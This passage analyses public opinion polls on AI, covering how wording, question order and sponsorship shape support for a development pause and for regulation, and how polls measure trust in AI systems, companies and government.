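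YouGov concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, at least for the versions it tested. The three results are close, but with about 333 people per version, that could easily happen even if the wording mattered. The standard error of the gap between 57% and 61% is √(0.57 × 0.43 / 333 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 333), or 3.8 points, which gives a margin of error of 7.5 points. Citing the letter could therefore have raised support by as much as 11 points or lowered it by 3. The critics' sentence lowered support by 1 point, but the true effect could have been a loss of 8. An experiment this size would miss a true effect of 8 points almost half the time and would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it were about 11 points. Weighting makes the estimates somewhat less precise.

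The letter was not needed to produce a majority, since the bare question still got 57% support and 22% opposition. But after criticism of its first poll, YouGov had moved the pause question after its questions on how humanity might end, so all three groups had just considered AI as a cause of extinction. That may have raised support in every version and left little room for the letter's warning to raise it further. Some respondents had probably also heard about the letter on the news.

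The drop from 69% to 61% can't come from the wording of the pause question, because both groups read the same text. It also exceeds the margin of error, which is about 5 points before weighting. The first poll was conducted shortly after the letter's release, and its respondents had answered only one earlier question, on whether AI would overtake human intelligence. Respondents in the second poll had first gone through nine possible causes of extinction. One would expect that list to raise support for a pause, though the eight other causes might also make AI look less special. The two polls can't separate the effect of the date from the effect of the earlier questions. Changing the order made no visible difference to concern about AI ending humanity, which was 46% in both polls.

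Rethink Priorities suggests that its poll found lower support for a pause because its text was more neutral. The poll also offered a neutral answer, but this can't account for much of the 9-point gap between its result and YouGov's version with critics. The share taking no side was only 4 points higher in Rethink's poll, and opposition was 5 points higher, though a neutral answer would normally reduce opposition. The text could explain the rest, because YouGov's experiment was too small to rule out an effect of that size. The sample could also explain it, because Rethink's Prolific respondents were unusually optimistic about AI, and Rethink found that people who expected more good than harm were especially likely to oppose a pause.

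### Regulation "like the FDA"

Results differed more between polls on regulation from the same year, though their wording was almost the same. In January 2023 Monmouth University asked whether people favoured having a federal agency regulate AI the way the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the approval of drugs and medical devices. It found 55% in favour and 41% opposed. Rethink Priorities asked a very similar question in April and estimated 70% in favour and 21% opposed. In September the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator (2023), a university policy group, asked about a federal agency without mentioning the FDA, and 62% supported one while 38% did not.

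Mentioning the FDA might raise support among people who associate it with safe medicines and lower it among people who associate it with delays. Among people who took a side, 57% favoured the agency in Monmouth's poll, 62% in Vanderbilt's and 77% in Rethink's. The gap between Monmouth's and Vanderbilt's figures is within sampling error. If the comparison had a strong effect in one direction, Vanderbilt's figure should be the highest or lowest of the three, but it falls in the middle.

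Monmouth's poll found the lowest support for a regulator, and its earlier questions don't explain why. Interviewers had just asked about machines hurting jobs, students cheating, AI overseeing safety at nuclear plants, and armed drones that decide which buildings to attack, all of which should have made a regulator more appealing.

Differences in who answered fit both polls better than any effect of the wording, though this explanation is a guess. In Monmouth's poll, 76% of adults under 35 favoured the agency, compared with just under half of older adults. Younger people were also less worried that AI could threaten humanity. Rethink adjusted its results for age, but 60-year-olds who do online studies for money may think more like 30-year-olds than most 60-year-olds do. If so, Rethink's sample would be both less worried about AI and keener to regulate it, an otherwise odd combination.

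A vaguer proposal may get more support because it gives people less to object to. Rethink Priorities cites a November 2022 Harris-MITRE poll in which 82% supported government regulation of AI. Rethink doesn't mention a new agency in its summary of the poll.

### Why some texts have large effects

Experiments on climate change suggest how much small changes to a questionnaire usually matter. Chen, MacInnis and colleagues (2021), in *Public opinion on climate change in the USA*, report all 110 experiments from five telephone surveys between 2012 and 2018, with 4,414 respondents from random samples. Of their 144 statistical tests, 31 (22%) were significant. About seven would have been significant by chance, and after correction for the number of tests only 7% to 9% remained so. Reporting every experiment is important because researchers often publish only those that worked, which makes wording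 effects look more common than they are.

Many of the tested changes resemble those that people complain about in AI polls. Warning respondents that a set of policies would raise the prices they pay had no significant effect in any of nine experiments. Replacing "would" with "could" in that warning also made no detectable difference. Changing question order had a significant effect in 14 of 58 experiments, and the average shift in those 14 was 6 points.

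One of the largest effects came from citing an authority, which unexpectedly lowered support. Interviewers asked about cap and trade, a system that limits emissions and lets companies trade permits. When they described it as a way to reduce companies' greenhouse gases, 62% of respondents were in favour. Support was only 49% when they said that, according to economists, it would probably lead companies to find the cheapest way to cut emissions. Respondents may distrust economists, or they may have disliked a policy that seemed designed to save companies money. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the same sentence introduced both the economists and the savings.

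Moderate effects could be more common than the low percentages suggest, because only about half of the experiments had more than an 80% chance of detecting what statisticians call a small effect. On a yes/no question with opinion evenly divided, that is a difference of 10 percentage points, which most newspapers would consider large. Americans had also been hearing about climate change for decades, so their opinions on it may be firmer than their opinions on AI.

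Immigration provides an example of a very large swing. Morris (2026), in *How you word a poll question can have a large impact*, surveyed 1,035 US adults for his newsletter, Strength In Numbers. He found that 45% supported and 47% opposed an "amnesty program" giving legal status to people who had entered the country illegally. A "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants got 76% support and 18% opposition. The net score therefore rose by 60 points, which Morris attributes entirely to the wording. (A person who switches sides moves a net score by twice as much as the share in favour, which rose by 31 points.)

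But the two questions describe different policies. The citizenship question limited the path to people who had lived in the country for at least ten years, paid taxes and passed a background check, while the amnesty question included no such conditions. A voter can support legal status for that group and oppose it for everyone else without contradiction. Some of the swing surely comes from the word "amnesty", but measuring how much would require two questions with the same conditions.

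The experiment on AI and the environment falls between these cases. Brodeur and colleagues found that the paragraph on AI's electricity use lowered ratings of AI's environmental impact by 29 points, but raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points on a scale of the same length. The paragraph on energy savings lowered that support by 4.2 points, which could be due to chance.

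The text's effect seems to depend most on what it changes. YouGov's sentences told people who wanted a pause and why without changing the proposal, whereas Morris's questions changed the proposal itself. Brodeur and colleagues gave people unfamiliar facts, which had a large effect on answers about the subject of those facts but a much smaller one on opinions about a related policy. If a well-informed person with firm views would have a reason to answer two versions of a question differently, a large gap between the results is not a sign of weak opinions.

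Some researchers deliberately inform respondents before questioning them. The Program for Public Consultation at the University of Maryland briefed 3,610 registered voters on AI before asking about regulation, and they endorsed seven proposals for regulating deepfakes and potentially harmful decisions by AI. Such a survey shows what voters might think after learning about an issue, so its results shouldn't be charted beside those of polls that gave respondents no information.

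### Polls by organisations with a stake

Campaign groups and companies commission many of the polls on AI policy, and they have some influence over what respondents read first. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in advanced AI development, published Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults. Respondents read a description of "Superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental tasks. The description ends with both sides of the debate, saying that proponents expect "enormous benefits" and critics warn of "extreme risks". But respondents also read that many AI researchers think the step from expert-level to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks, with no mention of researchers who disagree.

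The survey was otherwise fair to the case for AI. It asked about benefits as well as risks, and 83% called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI. The summary is less balanced. It describes 64% of adults as "not bought in" to superhuman AI, a group that includes the 30% who would never develop it. The rest of that group would develop it once it was confirmed to be safe and controllable, so the label could include people who are eager for safe superhuman AI.

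Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove safety. Respondents rated each approach separately and could support as many as they liked. Regulating AI like software got more support than the pause, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a pause to milder rules. If the questionnaire followed the order of the published slides, respondents had just rated 25 benefits and risks, including human extinction, before answering.

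The AI Policy Institute, which wants public oversight to reduce catastrophic risks from superintelligence, polled likely voters in competitive states and House districts in early 2026. *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% in both polls preferred "regulatory guardrails", while 6% in the states and 8% in the districts preferred no regulation. Someone who wants one modest safety rule and someone who wants to halt AI research would both have to choose guardrails. The exact wording is in separate toplines, not the press release, so a journalist who relies on the release can't tell what respondents understood by "guardrails".

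Industry groups do this too. TechNet (2025), a network of technology executives, announced that 75% of voters wanted a single national AI policy. It reports that in the same November poll, 69% called a single national standard important "so that AI start-ups and entrepreneurs can compete against bigger companies". That question gives respondents a reason to agree and none to disagree. In June, TechNet had found that 69% agreed that a "patchwork" of state laws would entrench big AI developers. That question combined an unflattering word for state laws with an agree/disagree format, which already favours agreement.

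Groups on the other side got the opposite result. The Institute for Family Studies found three-to-one opposition to a moratorium on state AI laws. It also asked voters whether Congress should prioritise making chatbots safer for children or advancing and subsidising the AI industry. That question is no fairer than TechNet's. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* also reports opposition to a ban that, according to the group's founder, would have stopped states from regulating AI without adding any federal protection. As with amnesty and the path to citizenship, the two camps asked about different policies. A voter can want one national standard and still object to removing state rules when nothing replaces them.

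### The dispute over Blue Rose

The most detailed public argument about a sponsored AI poll concerns Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026). Blue Rose is pollster David Shor's firm, and its slides end with tests of which videos increase support for Democrats. On 11 March it asked 6,594 people what the government's more important priority should be. Fifty-eight percent chose helping workers who lose their jobs to AI, even if that limits technology companies' profits. Another 20% chose giving the companies incentives to innovate so that America "outcompetes the rest of the world", even if they profit while eliminating American jobs. The other 22% were not sure.

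Respondents were choosing a priority for the government. They weren't asked whether AI increases wealth inequality, but Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find* presented this result as a judgment on the promise that AI's gains will trickle down.

In March 2026 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, criticized Blue Rose's report in *Polling as Propaganda*. The paper argues that the report poses a false choice between workers and companies, because technology that raises productivity also raises living standards. It accuses Blue Rose of priming respondents with talk of a "rigged" economy and of burying its most balanced finding, that 44% were optimistic about AI's future development and 41% pessimistic. It also objects to a test advertisement claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years.

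ITIF is right about the advertisement, for which the slides give no source, and right that the report serves a campaign. But the video tests were separate experiments, and nothing in the slides suggests that people watched the advertisement before giving their opinions on AI.

The slides contradict the accusation about priming. The language ITIF quotes comes from the summary Blue Rose wrote for its readers. Respondents got a two-sided question, and 64% said things in America are rigged for the elite while 26% said they are mostly fair. Blue Rose asked it in December 2025, in a different survey from the AI questions of January and March. Blue Rose doesn't publish the order of its questions, so it's still possible that others primed people. The March survey also asked how concerned people were about entire industries disappearing and young people finding fewer jobs. If those items came before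 the choice between workers and companies, they probably helped the workers' side.

Blue Rose put the balanced finding on the same slide as the one ITIF calls alarming, that 69% think AI more intelligent than humans would be mostly harmful. Neither figure is in the opening summary. ITIF leaves out a third result from that slide. When asked about AI's long-term impact "on society as a whole", 18% of respondents were optimistic and 39% pessimistic, a net score of −21. The net score on the question about AI's future development was +3, so each side could quote a result that suited it.

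ITIF could have argued more strongly that Blue Rose confuses general economic anxiety with fear of AI. In the March survey, 56% of respondents were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job within a year because of AI, and 52% were concerned about this happening for any reason. Job loss for any reason includes job loss to AI, so the second figure should be at least as high as the first. Probably most of the concern exists without AI, and mentioning AI adds a little.

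The most serious complaint is that the question poses a false choice. ITIF makes the question look more slanted than it is by leaving out the words about outcompeting the world, which are the best argument for the companies' side. Blue Rose could also reply that governments have to set priorities, so voters should be able to say which goal comes first even if both are achievable. However, the question is still lopsided, because technology companies lose some profit if workers are helped, while Americans lose their jobs if companies are helped. A fairer question would include some harm to ordinary people under either choice.

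Two other polls suggest how much that could matter. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which voters chose between developing AI carefully and developing it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. In the same week as Blue Rose's March survey, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked whether it was riskier to let companies develop AI with limited regulation or to impose strict rules that might let China take the lead.

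| Poll | Cost of the cautious option | Cautious | Other | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, December 2025 | None in the published summary | 80% | 20% | 60 |
| Blue Rose, March 2026 | Lower profits for technology companies | 58% | 20% | 38 |
| Napolitan, March 2026 | China might become the world leader in AI | 43% | 33% | 10 |

The cautious side's lead shrinks as the stated downside of caution gets closer to something voters care about. The polls used different samples and questions, so this pattern is only suggestive. But the cautious side leads in all three, including the poll that names the most worrying downside, so Blue Rose's general finding that more voters favor caution is more robust than the 38-point size of its lead.

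ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Several of these companies would pay for policies that Blue Rose found popular, such as a tax on the companies that profit most from AI. This funding is a reason to check ITIF's quotations against the original slides, but it doesn't determine whether ITIF's arguments about the questions are right.

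### Checking a sponsored poll

Readers can best judge a poll by starting with the full questionnaire. If a sponsor publishes only percentages, readers have to trust its paraphrase, and phrases like "guardrails" or "not bought in" may cover very different views. A result deserves little weight if the exact wording isn't available.

Question order is harder to find, but numbering sometimes reveals it. TechNet labels its question on a national standard TN12 and its question on who should make AI policy TN17. If the labels follow the order of the questionnaire, respondents had already read that a national standard helps start-ups compete when they chose whether Congress, the president or someone else should make AI policy. Gaps in the numbering show that the sponsor left out some questions.

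Writing the question that the sponsor's opponents would have asked helps to judge the balance, because it shows which arguments are missing. If only one side gets a reason, or only one side is given a drawback that voters would feel, the result is closer to an upper limit on support than an estimate of it. With two options, the pollster should also randomise which comes first. In all six of Chen and colleagues' two-option experiments, telephone respondents leaned towards the option they heard last, in two cases by 13 and 15 points.

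A poll's headline should match the result of a specific question. TechNet announced that Americans "overwhelmingly" prefer Congress to lead on AI policy, but 49% chose Congress when asked who should decide. The poll's other results are also worth reading, because a sponsor that asks twenty questions can usually find a result that suits it.

Sponsors who want outsiders to believe their results can split the ballot and report both the average across versions and the differences between them, as Chen and colleagues recommend. TechNet and Common Sense Media could even commission a joint survey in which half the sample reads TechNet's description of a bill and the other half reads Common Sense Media's.

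## What the answers show about trust in AI

Poll results on trust in AI vary as much as those on its impact. In spring 2026, 47% of US citizens told YouGov (2026) that they trusted AI at least a fair amount to provide accurate information. A few months earlier, *National AI Toplines* (2025), a poll by the campaign group Demand Progress, found that only 12% of likely voters trusted the companies developing AI to give enough priority to safety. The two results are compatible because the first question was about the accuracy of AI's answers and the second was about companies' priorities.

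*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) defines trust in AI as a willingness to be vulnerable to a system, for instance by following its recommendation or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well. So people trust a particular thing, usually for a particular task. A bookkeeper may trust a chatbot to draft a letter but not to decide which of her clients gets a loan. She may also doubt that the chatbot's maker will protect her data, that her bank will use AI fairly, or that the government will step in if they don't. If a pollster asks whether she "trusts AI", she has to guess which of these the question is about.

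### Why expected impact is not trust

A person can expect harm from a system that works as its makers intended. A bookkeeper could rely completely on accounting software that never made a mistake and still lose her job to it. Another person might think chatbots are useless but expect little harm from them, because he assumes nobody will take them seriously.

Many people who consider AI unsafe name harms that a system can cause even when it does what its user wants. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) reports what Americans wrote when the polling firm asked in what ways AI is unsafe. Mistakes and false output were the most common answer, at 21%, and another 7% mentioned bias. But 42% of the answers named harms that don't require the system to fail: malicious use (14%), dependence and loss of critical thinking (11%), jobs and the economy (9%), and deepfakes and impersonation (8%). The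 question assumed that AI is unsafe, and Civiqs left out people who disagreed, so these percentages don't represent the public as a whole.

In YouGov's survey, 47% of respondents trusted AI to provide accurate information, and 31% expected its effects on society to be positive. At least 16% therefore trusted the information without expecting a positive effect.

### Trust in systems, companies and government

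The table lists recent American results by object. The last column adds up the answers in the column before it.

| Object | Question | Answers counted as trust | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's output | YouGov, spring 2026: trust AI to "provide accurate information" | A great deal, a fair amount | 47% |
| AI's decisions | Same poll: trust AI to "make unbiased decisions" | Same | 32% |
| AI's decisions | Same poll: trust AI to "make ethical decisions" | Same | 23% |
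| AI developers | Demand Progress, November 2025: trust or distrust "the technology companies developing AI systems to adequately prioritize safety" | Trust | 12% |
| Heads of AI companies | Quinnipiac University, September 2026: trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot, some | 24% |
| Businesses using AI | Gallup, May 2026: trust businesses to use AI responsibly | A lot, some | 27% |
| Developers and users together | Pew, February 2026: confidence that US companies will act "responsibly" when they develop AI and use it | A great deal, quite a bit, some | 33% |
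| Government as regulator | Same poll: confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively" | Same | 25% |

The cleanest comparison comes from YouGov's poll, which asked the same 1,099 people about different tasks on the same scale. Trust was 24 points lower for ethical decisions than for accurate information, so changing the task alone can halve the result. Civiqs also found a difference when it asked two nearly identical questions in 2025. A third of Americans generally trusted AI to be helpful, but only 19% trusted it to be safe.

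Very few Americans trust AI companies strongly, and the total share who trust them depends on whether "some" counts as trust. In the topline from Pew Research Center (2026), 2% had a great deal of confidence in US companies, 6% quite a bit and 25% some. Without "some", the 33% in the table falls to 8%. Quinnipiac's 24% consists of 3% with a lot of trust and 21% with some.

Demand Progress did not offer a lukewarm answer like this. Its 2,257 respondents, from opt-in web panels, could choose trust, distrust or not sure, and 70% chose distrust. Someone with a little trust had to call it trust or distrust, which probably explains part of the gap between its 12% and Quinnipiac's 24%. The question was also specifically about giving safety adequate priority, which a company could fail to do while behaving well in other ways.

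The sponsor's purpose is obvious from the rest of the questionnaire, which asks Democrats whether they would back a primary challenger to a member of Congress who supported blocking state AI laws. But the trust question is listed first in the topline, and the list probably follows the order in which the questions were asked. The number of respondents falls from 2,257 at the start to 1,468 at the last question, as it would if people dropped out along the way. If so, the campaign questions came too late to influence the answers on trust. The 70% is also close to the 74% who told Quinnipiac they had not so much trust in AI leaders or none.

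"Businesses" covers more than "AI companies", since it includes banks, shops and employers. The result in Gallup's survey with Bentley University was down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20%, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. Pew asks about developing and using AI in a single question, so a person who trusts her hospital but not the maker of its software cannot answer accurately.

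People can also trust a technology's makers more than the technology. Ipsos (2026) added AI chatbots and tech entrepreneurs to the list of professions it asks people in 31 countries to rate. On average, 23% called chatbots trustworthy and 40% called them untrustworthy, compared with 31% and 25% for tech entrepreneurs. Americans trusted the entrepreneurs less, with 22% calling them trustworthy and 38% untrustworthy.

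### Wanting regulation and trusting the regulator

In summer 2026, 68% of respondents told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that government had done too little to regulate AI, 22% said about the right amount and 8% said too much. The question doesn't measure trust in government, though news stories could easily present the answers as distrust or as faith. A person who says "too little" may believe that officials would regulate AI well if they tried, or may have given up on them.

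Polls by Pew and Annenberg suggest that many people want more regulation from a government they doubt. In February, 67% told Pew they had "not too much" or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively. In Annenberg's spring wave, which overlapped with Pew's survey, 65% said government had done too little. If both polls describe the same public, at least 32% must hold both views. In the same Annenberg wave, 52% wanted the federal government to lead on regulation, 15% wanted the states to, and 33% were not sure.

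Party loyalty affects answers about "government", as some respondents were probably judging the current administration rather than the institution. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans said the government had done too little. Yet Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats are now also the more sceptical party about its ability to regulate AI. Between Pew's surveys of August 2024 and February 2026, the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, and the share with no confidence at all in the government rose from 21% to 26%, while low confidence in companies stayed at 59%.

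### The Melbourne and KPMG study

In the largest study of trust in AI, Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025. The professional services firm KPMG funded the study. They found that 46% of respondents were willing to trust AI, 35% were unwilling, and 19% were neither.

The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four versions of the question "How willing are you to trust AI", most of which named a specific application. The share who were willing was 45% for AI in general, 44% for generative AI, 42% for AI in human resources and 52% for AI in healthcare. The headline figure of 46% is an average over the four versions, and without healthcare it would be about 44%.

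Roughly 12,000 people answered each version in this split-ballot experiment, so chance can't explain the lead for healthcare, but the descriptions might explain some of it. People read that healthcare AI is used "to improve the diagnosis of disease", which assumes that it succeeds. They also read that doctors use it to inform their own decisions, so some of the willingness may be trust in doctors. Trust also varied within healthcare, where 57% were willing to share information with such a system and 48% were willing to rely on its output.

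Gillespie and colleagues call their samples representative because the samples match each country's population on age, gender and region, with a few exceptions. The respondents came from the panels of a commercial firm, Dynata, and may still differ from the population in other ways. In India, 87% of the sample had a university degree. The researchers acknowledge that their samples from emerging economies include too many graduates, who tend to trust AI more. When they repeated their comparisons with age and education held constant, the differences between countries remained. This supports the finding that people in emerging economies trust AI more (57% against 39% in advanced ones), but it does not correct India's own percentage for the excess of graduates.

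The study's publicity wrongly counted neutral answers as unwillingness to trust AI. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) says that more than half of people are "unwilling to trust AI", but that figure combines the 35% who were unwilling with the 19% who were neither willing nor unwilling. The report itself calls the combined 54% "wary", which is vague but defensible.

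Its questions on institutions have a similar problem. In advanced economies, 64% had "moderate to high" confidence in big technology companies to develop and use AI in the public's interest, and 58% had the same confidence in their government. The figures for high confidence alone are 30% and 26%.

### Views by level of use

People who use AI a lot are much less negative about it. Annenberg sorts respondents by how often they used AI in the past month, from never to "many times" or almost every day.

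| Group | Spring 2026: positive / negative on AI's impact on the US | Summer 2026: positive / negative |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 23% / 34% | 29% / 29% |
| Light users | 15% / 47% | 14% / 40% |
| Non-users | 11% / 46% | 9% / 54% |

The summer gap between heavy users and non-users is 45 points in net score. The margin of error on that gap is about 14 points after accounting for the survey's design effect, so the difference is real. The gap alone doesn't show that using AI leads people to trust it, though a company might draw that conclusion because it implies that gaining customers would reduce distrust.

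The table can't show that using AI makes people trust it. The question is about AI's impact on the country, not trust. Someone who thinks AI will ruin the country also has a good reason to avoid it, so the opinion could lead to the lack of use. A third factor may also produce both. Gillespie and colleagues found that people with high incomes or AI training used AI more and trusted it more, and high earners may have less to fear from AI whether or not they use it.

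Age does not explain the gap between users and non-users, at least in the United States. Only 15% of Annenberg's respondents under 30 were non-users, compared with 34% of those aged 65 and over, yet the younger group was more negative about AI's impact (47% against 30%). The gap between users and non-users of the same age may therefore be even wider than the table suggests. Civiqs found a similar pattern in 2025. It reported that 68% of adults aged 18 to 34 had used a chatbot, compared with 28% of those aged 65 and over, but 18% of each group trusted AI to be safe.

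The gap between heavy users and non-users also depends on the subject. On medical research, heavy users split 72% positive to 10% negative, and non-users 31% to 27%. On privacy there is almost no gap, with 69% of heavy users and 68% of non-users expecting a negative impact. If using AI created a general trust in it, heavy users should be less worried about privacy too. Perhaps people who use the tools learn what the tools can do for them, but little about how companies handle their data. But the same pattern could appear if people who were already enthusiastic about AI became its heavy users.

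Between the two waves, heavy users became more positive and non-users more negative. These changes look even more like an effect of use, but both are within sampling error. People also moved between the groups, with heavy users falling from 38% of adults to 34% and non-users rising from 16% to 21%.

When people stop using AI, the results for heavy users and non-users can change even if nobody changes their opinion. Suppose there are 100 heavy users, of whom 25 are positive and 35 negative, and 50 non-users, of whom 5 are positive and 23 negative. If ten of the negative heavy users give up AI, 28% of the remaining 90 heavy users are positive and 28% negative, while the negative share among the now 60 non-users rises from 46% to 55%. These invented numbers are close to Annenberg's real ones.

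To test whether using AI builds trust in it, researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of non-users free access to a chatbot and help getting started, then ask everyone the same trust questions months later. Without such an experiment, the best evidence would come from comparing people who started using AI between two interviews with similar people who didn't. Even then, the new users may have tried AI because their opinion of it had already improved.

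### More use and more negative views

Trust in AI has mostly fallen as its use has spread, which suggests that use does not build trust strongly. Gillespie and colleagues asked some of the same questions in 17 countries in 2022 and 2024. The share of employees who used AI at work rose from 54% to 67%, while the share of people willing to rely on AI fell from 52% to 43%. Worry about AI rose from 49% to 62%. In the United States, use at work rose from 37% to 66%, and average willingness to rely on AI fell from 4.2 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

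The same study reports a correlation of 0.48 between individuals' trust in AI and their use of it. People who use AI more tend to trust it more, but trust fell as use grew. Both can be true because the first users of a technology are mostly enthusiasts, while later users include people whose employer or school expects them to use it. Average trust among users then falls even if no individual's trust does. This can't explain a fall in trust across the whole population, however, which requires some people to have changed their minds. They might have done so because of news about AI, or because they used it and saw its mistakes.

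The researchers call the predictors of trust "drivers" and write that AI literacy "influences" it, but they also warn that their data cannot show causes, so these findings are best read as associations.

American polls from 2025 and 2026 mostly continue to show familiarity with AI rising without a rise in trust. Civiqs found that the share who had ever used a chatbot rose by 2 points between April and August 2025, while net trust in AI's safety fell from −43 to −46. Gallup found that 70% of Americans said they were at least somewhat knowledgeable about AI in 2026, up from 64% in 2024, while trust in businesses' use of AI stalled and more people said that AI does more harm than good. Annenberg's two waves are an exception because reported use fell. The drop may be seasonal, since the second wave took place in June and July, when students and teachers are on holiday.

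Separate totals for AI use and pessimism don't show whether the same people are in both groups, though headlines sometimes present the two as a contradiction within the same people. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports Pew's findings that 49% use chatbots and 40% expect AI to hurt society. Those groups could in theory be entirely separate, because the shares add up to less than 100%. Annenberg's breakdown shows that they do overlap, since 29% of heavy users and 40% of light users expect a negative impact.

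### How firmly people hold their views

A trend in opinion means little if people make up their answers on the spot. Annenberg interviewed the same people twice, about four months apart, and their answers on AI's impact correlated at 0.64. The correlation would have been close to zero if everyone had answered at random each time. Respondents' reports of how often they used AI correlated at 0.66, so their opinions were about as stable as their accounts of their own behaviour.

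That is good evidence that most answers are not pseudo-opinions, but many still could be. Suppose a share *s* of people have a fixed view and give the same answer twice, while everyone else picks at random from the same spread of answers. The correlation between the two interviews then equals *s*, so a correlation of 0.64 is consistent with 36% of people guessing. It is equally consistent with everyone having a real view and noise making up 36% of the variation in answers, or with everyone answering without error and some people changing their minds.

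A third interview would help distinguish noise or guessing from steady changes of mind. The first and third answers should correlate at about 0.64 again if the cause is noise or guessing, but at only about 0.41 (0.64 × 0.64) if people are steadily changing their minds. If the cause is guessing, everyone who changed their answer between the first two interviews would be a guesser, so their second answers would not predict their third.

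The figure also covers only 1,089 of the 1,241 people who took part twice. The other 152 presumably answered "not sure" at least once, so it leaves out some of the least certain people. Stable answers also don't show that people know much about AI. Someone who has never thought about it could give the same answer twice out of party loyalty or general pessimism about technology. And the 0.64 applies only to a broad question. Annenberg asked about different areas in each wave, so the stability of answers on competition with China is unknown.

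### Following the same people

Interviewing the same people again also protects against misreading a trend, because the average change in their answers can't come from a change in who took part. Annenberg publishes both calculations.

| Answer | Change between full samples (95% interval) | Average change within the same people (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | −2.4 (−7.2 to +2.4) | −1.4 (−5.1 to +2.3) |
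| Government has done too little | +2.5 (−2.1 to +7.2) | +3.4 (−0.3 to +7.1) |
| Government has done too much | +0.1 (−2.8 to +2.9) | −0.6 (−3.1 to +1.9) |

None of these changes is significant by either method, whereas the rise in opposition to local data centres is significant by both. The rise in "too little" answers from 65% to 68% doesn't establish that demand for regulation is growing, although the within-person result makes that more plausible.

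The intervals in the last column are narrower because a person's two answers tend to be similar. If *σ*² is the variance of the answers, *r* their correlation and *n* the number of people, the variance of the average change is 2*σ*²(1 − *r*)/*n*. For two separate samples of the same size it is 2*σ*²/*n*, so a panel gains more precision when the correlation is higher.

The share of respondents expecting a negative impact changed little between the waves, but roughly a quarter of respondents appear to have moved into or out of that group. About 14% left it and 12% or 13% joined. These estimates come from the interval for negative impact and assume the survey's usual design effect.

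Tracking people chosen by their first answer can mislead. People who said "very negative" in spring will look less negative in summer, and those who said "very positive" will look less positive, even if opinion hasn't moved, because some of them gave an unusually extreme answer the first time. A journalist who tracked only the "very negative" group would wrongly conclude that critics were warming to AI. Tracking a group defined by something other than the answer, such as everyone who was a heavy user in spring, mostly avoids this problem and would also remove the effect of people switching between use groups.

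A weakness of panels is that the first interview may change people's answers in the second. Someone who had never considered AI's impact on the country may start to notice news about it after a pollster asks. Comparing the panel's answers with those of new respondents in the second wave would show whether this had happened.

### A model set of trust questions

The following questions cover each object of trust separately. Unless the table lists others, the answer options are "a great deal", "a fair amount", "not much", "not at all" and "not sure".

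| Question | Reason |
|---|---|
| How much do you trust AI chatbots, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, to give accurate answers to factual questions? | Names one kind of system and one task |
| The last time you acted on information from a chatbot, did you check it elsewhere first? (Yes, no, never acted on any, can't remember) | Measures reliance as behaviour, which may differ from stated trust |
| How much would you trust an AI system to decide who gets a bank loan? | Separates decisions from information. Half the sample should read that a bank employee reviews each decision |
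| How much do you trust the companies that build AI to delay a product if they find that it is unsafe? | Tests developers on a specific act that costs them something |
| How much do you trust businesses such as banks and shops to treat customers fairly when they use AI? | Keeps users of AI apart from its developers |
| How much do you trust businesses such as banks and shops to treat customers fairly in general? | Shows how much of the distrust has nothing to do with AI |
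| How much do you trust the federal government to regulate AI effectively? | Measures confidence in the regulator |
| Should the federal government regulate AI more than it does now, less, or about the same? | Measures demand for regulation, which can be high when confidence is low |

The question about checking AI output matters because people may rely on AI more than they say they trust it. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, two in three employees said they had relied on AI output without evaluating it.

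Pollsters should ask any question on AI's overall impact before this set and the question on how often people use AI after it, so that thinking about trust or recalling a recent success with a chatbot doesn't affect later answers. The two questions about businesses should go to separate random halves of the sample, since someone who has just answered one may repeat that answer on the other. Asking the whole set again a few months later, of the same people and some new ones, would show which kinds of trust are stable and whether people come to trust AI more after they start using it.
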